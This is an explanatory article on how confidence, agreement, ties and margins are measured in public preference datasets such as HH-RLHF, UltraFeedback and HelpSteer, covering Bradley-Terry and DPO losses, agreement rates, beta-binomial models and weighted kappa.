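# Confidence in public preference datasets: what agreement, ties and margins reveal about how the data were made

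## Preference pairs and the different meanings of confidence

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgment of which response is better. AI systems write most of the responses. Developers use these datasets to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers closer to what people want.

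A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which includes bad advice and broken code as well as good examples of both. Further training then has to steer it towards the good examples. People could write ideal answers for the model to imitate, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) observes that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Careful comparisons still take time and money, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) points out that developers often fall back on a small number of public datasets.

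The label on a pair usually records only which response won. It doesn't show whether almost all raters would choose the same response, as when one answer is correct and the other is garbled, or whether they would choose nearly at random, as with two competent cover letters. The preference probability, p, distinguishes these cases. It is the chance that a rater drawn from a stated pool prefers the first response. The pool has to be stated because the same two pieces of code might have a p of 0.9 among programmers and 0.5 among everybody else. A dataset's confidence distribution is how its pairs are spread between p near 0.5 and p near 0 or 1. Researchers can't observe p directly, and the various numbers they call "confidence" are all attempts to estimate it.

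### The main public datasets

The datasets differ most visibly in who does the judging. In order of release:

- Summarize from Feedback (2020): labelers whom OpenAI hired and trained compared 64,832 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.
- HH-RLHF (2022): crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at each turn. The source is Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.
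- OpenAssistant (2023): Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, recruited more than 13,000 volunteers, who wrote replies and ranked them.
- Chatbot Arena conversations (2023): members of the public voted between two anonymous chatbots, which gave Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, about 30,000 votes in a month.
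- UltraFeedback (2023): no person rated anything. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 score four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts.
- PKU-SafeRLHF (2024): a team of more than 28 annotators worked jointly with AI, and Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness.
- MultiPref (2024): two crowdworkers and two experts with a relevant graduate degree judged each of 10,461 pairs, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a later study that trained on the data.
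- HelpSteer2-Preference (2024): Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, sent each pair to three to five paid annotators from the vendor Scale AI.
- HelpSteer3-Preference (2025): more than 6,400 paid annotators took part, among them specialists in science, programming and particular languages, for Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

### From hidden scores to a probability

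To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some link between the quality of single responses and the choices raters make between two of them. Nearly all methods take that link from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies rankings of sports teams and chess players. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that p depends only on the difference between the two scores:

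$$p = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores of the first and second response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The last column below uses Bai and colleagues' conversion of about 174 chess-style Elo points per unit of score.

| Score difference | p | Odds for the first response | Elo difference |
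|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.2 to 1 | 35 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 191 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 512 |

Only the difference between the two scores affects p, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and a score of 4 means little without the score of another response to the same prompt. The curve flattens at the ends. Raising p from 0.55 to 0.75 takes 0.9 more units of score difference, raising it from 0.75 to 0.95 takes about twice that, and no finite difference gives a p of exactly 1.

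The model's assumption about people can be wrong. If raters prefer A to B with probability 0.75 and B to C with probability 0.75, the two score differences of 1.1 add up to 2.2, so the model predicts that they prefer A to C with probability 0.90. Real raters may not match that prediction. A pool of raters might even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

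### Two ways to train on pairs

A reward model is a model that learns from preference pairs to give a score to a single response. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a final layer that outputs one number. Training then minimises this loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

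Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater chose (the winner), and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected (the loser). $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs, and $r_\phi$ is the score from the reward model with parameters $\phi$. The logarithm is natural. Suppose the model scores one response 1.1 above the other, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75 that the rater chose the higher-scoring response. The loss for the pair is 0.29 if the rater did choose that response and 1.39 if the rater chose the other.

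In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is used to train a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, reward minus that penalty, and worked out which language model would maximise it exactly. They then turned the solution round, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the best language model:

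$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

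It has the same shape as the reward-model loss. In place of a reward model's score stands an implicit reward, $s_\theta$, which comes from the language model's own probabilities:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is fixed and is normally a copy of the language model from before preference training. The positive number $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

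Take a $\beta$ of 0.1, and suppose training has made the chosen response 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model and the rejected one 3,000 times less probable. In logarithms these changes are about 3 and −8, the difference between them is 11, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1.1, or once more a probability of 0.75. (The ratios look extreme, but the probability of a whole response is a product over perhaps hundreds of words.)

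Both losses take a winner and a loser as input, but not how clear the choice was, so a pair with a p of 0.55 enters training in the same form as one with a p of 0.95. Anyone who wants to treat the two pairs differently has to measure the clarity of each choice first.

### Five measurements called confidence

The most direct estimate of p is the vote share, the fraction of a pair's raters who preferred the first response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes estimating it by asking M people, counting each vote as 1 or 0, and taking the mean. The result can serve as a soft label, a training label between 0 and 1 that represents an estimated preference probability. Rounding it to the side with more votes gives a majority label, which discards the size of the majority. With few raters the estimate is crude. Three people can produce only the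 values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and when p is 0.75 all three will pick the first response 42 percent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison, and a single vote always gives a share of 0 or 1, even when p is near 0.5.

Preference strength is a single rater's report of how much better one response is than the other. Annotators for both HelpSteer preference datasets chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, while MultiPref has two grades, "slight" and "clear". The labelers in Summarize from Feedback used a nine-point scale to report how confident they were that one summary was better, rather than how much better it was. The two can differ, since a rater can be quite certain that a letter with one fewer spelling mistake is slightly better. Neither scale is defined in terms of probability, so "slightly better" could mean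 0.55 or 0.8.

When raters give each response its own rating, the score gap is the difference between the two ratings. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It read all four responses to a prompt together, which Cui and colleagues hoped would keep its standard steady. HelpSteer2-Preference can be used to test how well score gaps substitute for direct comparison, because its annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 and then stated a preference. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the gap in helpfulness. Differences of 3 or 4 points accounted for 93.4 percent of the strong preferences. The match is much weaker when scores are close. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. A gap of zero on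 a five-point scale is therefore weak evidence of a tie, since two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is clearly better.

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person. Zheng and colleagues distinguish judges that pick a winner or declare a tie from judges that grade one answer at a time. A judge that picks a winner can also yield the probability it assigns to answering "first" rather than "second". That number describes one model's uncertainty about its own verdict. It may track how divided people are, but it doesn't come from a pool of raters, so the match has to be checked.

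The reward margin is the difference between the scores that a trained model gives to the two responses. The logistic function turns this margin into a probability, which Shen and colleagues use as the reward model's confidence. A model trained with DPO also provides a margin, calculated from its implicit rewards. The margin is indirect evidence because the model learned its scores from earlier labels, and the model can be wrong even when the margin is large. In an example from Bai and colleagues, their reward models gave a much higher score to a fluent but subtly inaccurate account of American presidential elections than to a reply that admitted ignorance.

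Agreement and margin can differ widely for the same pair. In an invented example, the prompt asks for a two-sentence apology to a neighbour for last night's noise. Both responses are polite, and the first also promises to finish earlier next time. Three raters each call the first response "slightly better", so agreement is unanimous but the margin is small.

| Measurement | Value for the invented pair | Reading on its own |
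|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 3 of 3, or 1 | as clear as possible |
| Preference strength | "slightly better", 1 on a scale to 3 | close |
| Score gap | 4 and 4 out of 5, or 0 | tied |
| AI judge's probability | 0.80 | fairly clear |
| Reward margin | 0.2, or a probability of 0.55 | almost a coin flip |

These values can all be correct. If everybody notices the same small advantage, p is close to 1 even though the choice matters little. Vote share measures how widely people share a preference, and preference strength measures how much they think the choice matters. The Bradley–Terry model can represent only one of the two. If it were fitted to votes, it would give the promise to finish earlier a large score difference because nobody voted against it.

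### Equal responses and divided raters

A near-tie is a pair whose p falls within a stated range around 0.5, such as 0.45 to 0.55. It differs from a declared tie, where a rater has picked an explicit "equal" option. A near-tie can occur because everyone finds the two responses about equally good, so that each rater's choice is close to arbitrary. It can also occur because raters firmly disagree, as when half want a blunt answer and half want a gentle one.

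In HelpSteer2-Preference, a mean rating near zero can reflect either weak preferences or strong disagreement. Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no "equal" option. One pair might receive −1, −1 and +1. The mean is −0.33, every rater saw only a slight difference, and the responses are probably much alike. Another might receive −3, −1, +2 and +3. The mean is 0.25, also close to zero, but three of the four raters saw a substantial difference and disagreed about which response was better. This is a diverging preference, in which raters prefer different responses and at least one has more than a slight preference.

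The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish the hedged pair from the divided pair, because it gives each response one score for the whole pool of raters. Suppose half the raters choose as if the score difference were +2.94 and the other half as if it were −2.94. They prefer the first response with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, so the pooled p is 0.5 and the fitted difference is zero, as it would be for two identical responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also conflates the two cases. It justifies soft labels on the grounds that preferences vary across individuals, yet it interprets a label of 0.5 as meaning that the two answers are equally good. That interpretation fits the hedged pair, but nearly everyone asked about the divided pair considers one answer better.

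The two cases also differ in practice. When the responses are equally good, a chatbot can give either one without disappointing anyone, but when raters are divided, any single answer will serve a good part of the audience worse. Raters can also disagree because some were careless. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues take a wide spread of ratings as a sign that either the task was too subjective or some annotators missed something important. If only half the raters caught an error in one response, the labels need better checking, and a label of 0.5 would treat the oversight as a difference in taste.

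Votes alone cannot separate the causes of an even split, however many people vote, because each cause can produce the same 50–50 result. Strength ratings help, as the two sets of numbers show. Asking the same people twice would also help, because raters who see no real difference should switch sides more often than raters with firm tastes. A dataset that keeps only one binary label per pair allows neither check.

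## What an agreement rate says about the spread of confidence

When two or more people judge the same pairs, developers usually report how often the judges agreed. This agreement rate depends on the confidence distribution, but very different distributions can produce the same rate, so a high rate is only limited evidence that most comparisons were clear.

### From preference probability to agreement

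Take a pair with preference probability p, and two raters who come from the same pool, judge independently and must each pick a side. Both pick the first response with probability p², and both pick the second with probability (1 − p)². The expected agreement rate, A, is the average of that sum over all pairs in the dataset:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

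The product p(1 − p) is 0 when every rater would choose the same response and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when raters would split evenly. An agreement rate determines only the average of this product, and different distributions of p can have the same average.

If raters agree 63 percent of the time, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.185. At least two kinds of dataset fit that rate. In the first, the leaning dataset, every pair has the same moderate lean, with a p of about 0.755 for the more popular response, so agreement is 0.755² + 0.245², or about 0.63. In the second, the mixed dataset, raters are certain about 26 percent of the pairs and choose at random on the other 74 percent, so agreement is 0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 0.5, or 0.63. If a near-tie is a pair with p between 0.45 and 0.55, the leaning dataset has no near-ties, while 74 percent of the pairs in the mixed dataset are near-ties.

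The two datasets are quite different to train on. In the leaning dataset, a single vote goes to the less popular response about a quarter of the time, but every pair has a real preference to learn. In the mixed dataset, 74 percent of the labels are random and the rest always match the pool's preference. Higher agreement rates are ambiguous in the same way. Agreement of 73 percent fits a dataset in which every pair has a p of about 0.84, and equally one in which 46 percent of pairs are certain and 54 percent are coin flips.

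An agreement rate determines the spread of confidence only at the extremes. Agreement of 100 percent requires every pair to be certain, and agreement of 50 percent requires every pair to be evenly split. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the second case with a large set of possibly biased coins, each flipped twice. If heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails each turn up for about a quarter of the coins, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because substantial bias would produce more matching flips.

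The agreement rate also depends on whether raters answer independently. Suppose raters are equally likely to choose either response in every pair, but the second rater can see the first rater's answer and copies it on 26 percent of the pairs. Agreement is again 63 percent, even though none of the comparisons is clear.

### Raters from different pools

*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on calibrating AI judges to human preferences, defines p in a way that shows where the formula stops working. Each rater has a personal probability of preferring a given response, and p is the average of these over a population. Two raters drawn afresh from that population therefore share the same p. An expert and a crowdworker don't. If the expert's pool has probability p and the crowdworker's pool has probability q, they agree with probability

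$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

In the earlier example of two pieces of code, with a p of 0.9 among programmers and 0.5 among everybody else, two programmers agree 82 percent of the time, but a programmer and a layperson agree only 50 percent of the time. Putting that 50 percent into the one-pool formula would give a p of 0.5 for everybody, which is wrong for the programmers. If the second pool had a q of 0.1, agreement between the pools would fall to 18 percent, even though each group would have a clear favourite. A single pool cannot have an expected agreement rate below 50 percent on forced choices.

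Agreement between pools thus measures how much two groups tend to prefer the same responses. This applies to the crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref, and to any comparison between people and an AI judge. It also applies when the same two people label a whole dataset, because each person is then a pool of one.

Close calls also make it harder to check annotators by comparing their labels with an expert's, as developers often do. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives the expected match rate as (1 + cη)/2, where η is the annotator's quality and c is the average underlying agreement between the annotator's and the expert's preferences. With a c of 0.1, a fully careful annotator (η = 1) matches the expert 55 percent of the time, and one who guesses (η = 0) matches 50 percent. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence of poor work when most comparisons are close calls.

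### How far to trust a few votes

Individual votes in a released dataset may help resolve the ambiguity because they give a vote share for each pair, but that share is a noisy estimate when there are few raters. *Judging with Confidence* proves that the share from m independent raters equals p, the probability that a rater prefers a given response, on average and has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. With four raters and p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25, which is half the distance from a tie to certainty.

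| p | Three raters unanimous | Four raters unanimous | Four raters split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 25% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 66% | 5% |

When each rater has a 70 percent chance of preferring the more popular response (p = 0.7), three raters are unanimous 37 percent of the time and four raters only 25 percent. A dataset with three raters per pair will have a larger share of unanimous pairs than one with four, even if the responses and the rater pool are identical. When p is 0.5, three raters who must pick a side still always produce a majority label, and four raters tie only 37.5 percent of the time. Majority labels can also be wrong about which response is more popular. At a p of 0.7, this happens with three raters 22 percent of the time.

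Placing p within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 385 votes when p is near 0.5:

$$m = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

Showing that raters have any preference at all can take more votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that a test needs about 2.63/δ² votes to tell p from 0.5 with 90 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, where δ is the distance between p and 0.5. If p is 0.55, the test needs 1,051 votes. Telling the careful annotator above from one who guesses would take about as many checks. Lee's data compare whole models and pool votes over many prompts, which is why each comparison can have hundreds of votes. A single pair of responses more typically gets three to five.

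Lee's number also assumes that votes are independent. With a correlation of 0.0001 between votes, the number of votes needed for a p of 0.55 rises to 1,174, and with a correlation of 0.001 no number is enough. Lee found almost no such correlation among Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt.

### Estimating the distribution from many pairs

Collecting 385 votes on each of 10,000 pairs is impractical. But the distribution of p across the dataset is easier to estimate than any individual p, because errors on single pairs partly cancel across thousands of pairs. Tian and colleagues show that with t votes per pair, the counts give information only about the averages of p, p² and so on up to the t-th power. Two votes per pair give the averages of p and p², which together determine the agreement rate.

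A third vote adds less than one might expect. Which response comes first is arbitrary, so after shuffling the order, the distribution is symmetric around 0.5, and symmetry already determines the average of p³. The chance that three raters are unanimous is 1 − 3p(1 − p), which depends on the same product as agreement does. In both the leaning and the mixed dataset, three raters are unanimous on 44.5 percent of pairs. A fourth vote finally separates them:

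| Distribution with 63% agreement | Near-ties (p from 0.45 to 0.55) | Votes 4–0 | Votes 3–1 | Votes 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning: every pair at 0.755 | 0% | 32.8% | 46.6% | 20.5% |
| Mixed: 26% certain, 74% coin flips | 74% | 35.3% | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| Beta-shaped | 12% | 33.7% | 43.3% | 23.0% |

With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error on the share of 2–2 splits is about 1.3 percentage points, so a 7-point gap between leaning and mixed would be easy to see. But modest violations of independence could obscure such differences, which are small compared with the differences in near-ties.

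The last row of the table comes from the usual tool for this job, the beta-binomial model. It assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each pair draws its p from that curve, and its raters then vote independently with that p. The chance that k of n raters prefer the first response is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{B(k+\alpha,\; n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

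where B is the beta function, a standard function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting the model means choosing the α and β that best reproduce the observed vote counts. *Probabilistic Models of Profiles for Voting by Evaluation* (2024) gives formulas that need only the mean and variance of the counts. In that paper's data, grades that voters gave to candidates, the beta-binomial fitted better than a plain binomial, which has no room for variation in p.

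For preference pairs in shuffled order, α and β are equal, and the agreement rate alone determines their common value:

$$\alpha = \beta = \frac{1-A}{2A-1}$$

At 63 percent agreement this gives 1.42, and the distribution of p is a low dome that peaks at 0.5. At 73 percent it gives 0.59, and the distribution is U-shaped, with most pairs near 0 or 1. At two thirds it gives exactly 1, and the distribution is flat, with every value of p equally common.

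This method gets a whole distribution from one number only by assuming the distribution's shape. Fitted to the average vote counts of the mixed dataset, the formulas give the same dome as they do for the leaning dataset, with 12 percent near-ties, when the mixed dataset actually has 74 percent. A beta curve can have one hump or pile up at the ends, but it can't have a cluster of evenly split pairs in the middle and clusters of pairs with certain outcomes at both ends. Anyone with four or more votes per pair can check the fit by comparing the predicted 2–2 splits with the observed ones.

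Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, estimate the distribution of p without assuming a beta shape. They consider every distribution between 0 and 1 and pick one that makes the observed counts most likely. They measure error by how far, on average, the values of p would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. If every p is 0.5, an estimate with all values at 0.45 is off by 0.05, and an estimate with half the values at 0 and half at 1 is off by 0.5.

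By that measure, a plain histogram of vote shares is a poor estimate no matter how many pairs there are. Its error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of votes per pair, while the error of Vinayak and colleagues' method shrinks in inverse proportion to the number itself when votes per pair are few. Because their method makes no assumptions about the distribution, several distributions can fit the counts equally well. Tian and colleagues also prove that, with t votes per item, the worst-case error of any method stays above 1/(4t), or about 0.06 for four votes, even with unlimited items.

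An estimate for the whole dataset can improve the estimate for a single pair. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) explains, for the related problem of crowdworker accuracy, that a beta distribution updates by addition. After n₁ votes for one side and n₂ for the other, the parameters become α + n₁ and β + n₂. If all three votes on a pair favor one side, the raw share is 1. The estimate of p is 4.42/5.84, or 0.76, starting from the dome for 63 percent agreement, and 0.86 starting from the U-shape for 73 percent agreement. The second estimate is higher because clear pairs are more common in that dataset, so a unanimous vote there deserves more trust.

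All of this requires independent votes, so ten verdicts from one AI judge can't substitute for the votes of ten raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulates what happens when ten repeated judgments of each item are correlated, as they may be when a single language model makes all ten. At a correlation of 0.50, the beta-binomial model's interval for how common a category is contained the true value 75 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a plain binomial model. At higher correlations, the beta-binomial model corrected less of the bias.

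### Weighted kappa

Exact agreement is too strict a test for ratings of preference strength. It would treat "slightly better" against "better" as no different from "much better" in opposite directions. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, and it also compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce. In the notation of *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for collaborative annotation, the version with quadratic weights on a scale from 0 to N is

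$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{N^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items to which one rater gave grade i and the other gave grade j, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

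Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, use an example from obstetrics that is small enough to work by hand. Two experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate:

| | Expert 2: normal | Expert 2: suspicious | Expert 2: pathological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: normal | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Expert 1: suspicious | 0 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
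| Expert 1: pathological | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 |

The experts agreed on 23 of the 33 recordings, or 70 percent, and were one step apart on the other 10. Quadratic weighting gives one step a weight of 1/4 and two steps a weight of 1, so the observed disagreement is 10/33 × 1/4, or 0.076. Given their totals, chance alone would put the experts one step apart 46 percent of the time and two steps apart 21 percent of the time, a weighted disagreement of 0.326. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.076/0.326, or 0.77. It would be 0.66 with linear weights (1/2 and 1) and 0.55 with no weighting.

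In preference datasets, different people usually rate different items, and often more than two people rate each item. *TripleGrader* handles this by averaging the disagreement over all pairs of raters within an item and calculating the chance level from the pooled grades.

### Why two kappas are hard to compare

Kappa depends on the choice of categories as well as the choice of weights. The experts' judgments would give a kappa of 0.74 if the heart-rate scale had combined "suspicious" with "pathological", and 0.56 if it had combined "normal" with "suspicious".

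İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, encountered both problems when they compared three AI models with a panel of surgeons. The models matched the panel's verdicts at almost identical rates, between 50.6 and 51.8 percent, yet their linear weighted kappas ranged from 0.191 down to 0.076. The models differed in how often they chose answers at the top of the scale, which changed the chance term. When the researchers merged the five answer options into three categories differently, a different model ranked first. They concluded that kappa could not be used to rank the models.

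*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports quadratic weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The gap doesn't show which raters were more consistent, because MultiPref's raters compared responses directly and could declare a tie, while the HelpSteer2 preferences are differences between two separate scores.

Kappa also depends on which items are in the dataset. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that with quadratic weights it estimates reliability, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between items. If the items are much alike, their differences add little variation, and kappa can be close to 0 even when raters rarely differ by much.

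For forced choices in shuffled order, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. Kappa is 0.26 for both the leaning and the mixed dataset, so it doesn't distinguish the shapes of their distributions any better than the agreement rate does. Kappa also depends on the order of the responses. If a file of the leaning dataset had the same votes but listed the more popular response first in every pair, chance agreement would rise to 63 percent, the same as observed agreement, and kappa would drop to 0.

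Filtering has a similar effect. Removing half of the coin flips from the mixed dataset raises agreement from 63 to 71 percent and kappa from 0.26 to 0.41, though the raters are no better than before. Removing the certain pairs instead lowers kappa to 0. The distortion is worst when developers use the same votes to filter and to measure agreement. If three raters tossed coins on every pair and the developers kept only the unanimous pairs, a quarter would remain, with perfect agreement and a kappa of 1.

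Many papers use verbal grades for ranges of kappa, such as "fair" or "substantial" agreement, but these grades don't account for any of this, and Vanbelle and colleagues advise against them. They recommend reporting kappa alongside a plain measure, such as the percentage of agreement, and showing how the items are spread over the scale. Readers could calculate any of these figures themselves if a preference dataset included the individual votes on every pair, including the pairs that filtering removed.

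## How prompts and response pairs create close calls

Developers determine much of a dataset's confidence distribution when they choose its prompts and responses, before anyone rates them. Raters tend to disagree when a prompt allows many good answers, and each rater may be close to indifferent when the two responses are very similar.

### Prompts with many good answers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) sort preference pairs by whether the prompt has one correct answer or several, and by whether the two responses are distinguishable or paraphrases of each other. Two responses can be paraphrases whether the prompt has one correct answer, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", or thousands, such as "Suggest a name for my cat".

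To test whether these categories matter, the researchers drew 25 pairs from each of six datasets, including HH-RLHF, Summarize from Feedback and UltraFeedback. Three annotators assigned the 150 pairs to categories by majority vote. They also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers averaged these answers to estimate p, though the estimate rests on three people's guesses about other people's preferences rather than on votes for the responses. The annotators judged that 106 of the prompts had several correct answers, but that the two responses paraphrased each other in only 26 of the pairs.

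The researchers then compared the estimates with the predictions of a popular reward model from the Open Assistant project. In the table below, the error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and the estimated preference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Pairs | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.263 |
| Single correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.163 |
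| Distinguishable responses | 124 | 0.640 | 0.244 |
| Paraphrases | 26 | 0.631 | 0.176 |

The reward model did worse on prompts with several correct answers. Correlation alone could mislead here, because it tends to fall when the estimates bunch around 0.5, but the error was larger too. The correlation gap also appeared separately in the datasets the model had trained on (0.691 against 0.835) and in those it hadn't (0.251 against 0.694), although the last figure comes from only 10 pairs. (The paper's subgroup sizes add up to 100 and 50 pairs rather than 106 and 44, so some of its counts must be wrong.)

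The results for paraphrases don't match the abstract's claim that reward models correlate weakly with preferences there too. The correlation was almost the same as for distinguishable responses, and the error was smaller. The smaller error makes sense because a reward model should give two paraphrases similar scores, and a prediction near 0.5 will usually be right. With only 26 pairs, though, the 95 percent interval around the correlation runs from about 0.32 to 0.82, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The experiment also measures where a reward model goes wrong, which is only indirect evidence of where the near-ties are.

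*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from votes. The researchers collected 25 judgments on each of 500 response pairs, with ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts taken from real chats. With 25 votes, the standard error of a vote share is at most 0.1. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Open-ended prompts are common. When the researchers had GPT-4o sort short English queries from real users, it classed about three quarters as open-ended. But they collected no votes on closed-ended prompts, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement arises because the prompts are open-ended.

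However, open prompts don't seem to produce more declared ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets in which users compared two anonymous models. Users declared a draw in 30 to 40 percent of votes. For 3,000 of the votes, GPT-4.1 rated the prompt from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 percent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. Users were more likely to pick a winner on the most subjective prompts than on others.

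This fits the other two studies. When two answers to an easy question are both correct, the user has no reason to prefer either. But a user who sees two poems probably likes one better, even if the next user would pick the other. If each pair gets only one vote, the poems usually appear in the data as a clear win for one of them.

### Responses that barely differ

Shen and colleagues measured how alike the two responses in a pair are. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings u and v:

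$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The embeddings came from a small general-purpose model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and several alternatives gave highly correlated results.

HH-RLHF has many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback. A likely reason is that the HH-RLHF responses come from a single family of models, while Cui and colleagues used a varied pool of models for UltraFeedback. The two datasets also have different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model family.

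Shen and colleagues then tested whether dissimilar pairs are better for training. They called pairs with a similarity below 0.8 "high information" and trained reward models either on those pairs or on random samples of the same size. The choice made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, often predicted held-out preferences more accurately after training on the dissimilar pairs. Perhaps larger models can detect subtle differences that a small one misses, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

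Two responses can be similar even when the choice between them is easy. "Your train leaves at 3 pm" and "Your train leaves at 4 pm" have nearly the same embedding, but everyone who knows the timetable will choose the same one. Raters can also split evenly over two poems that have little in common.

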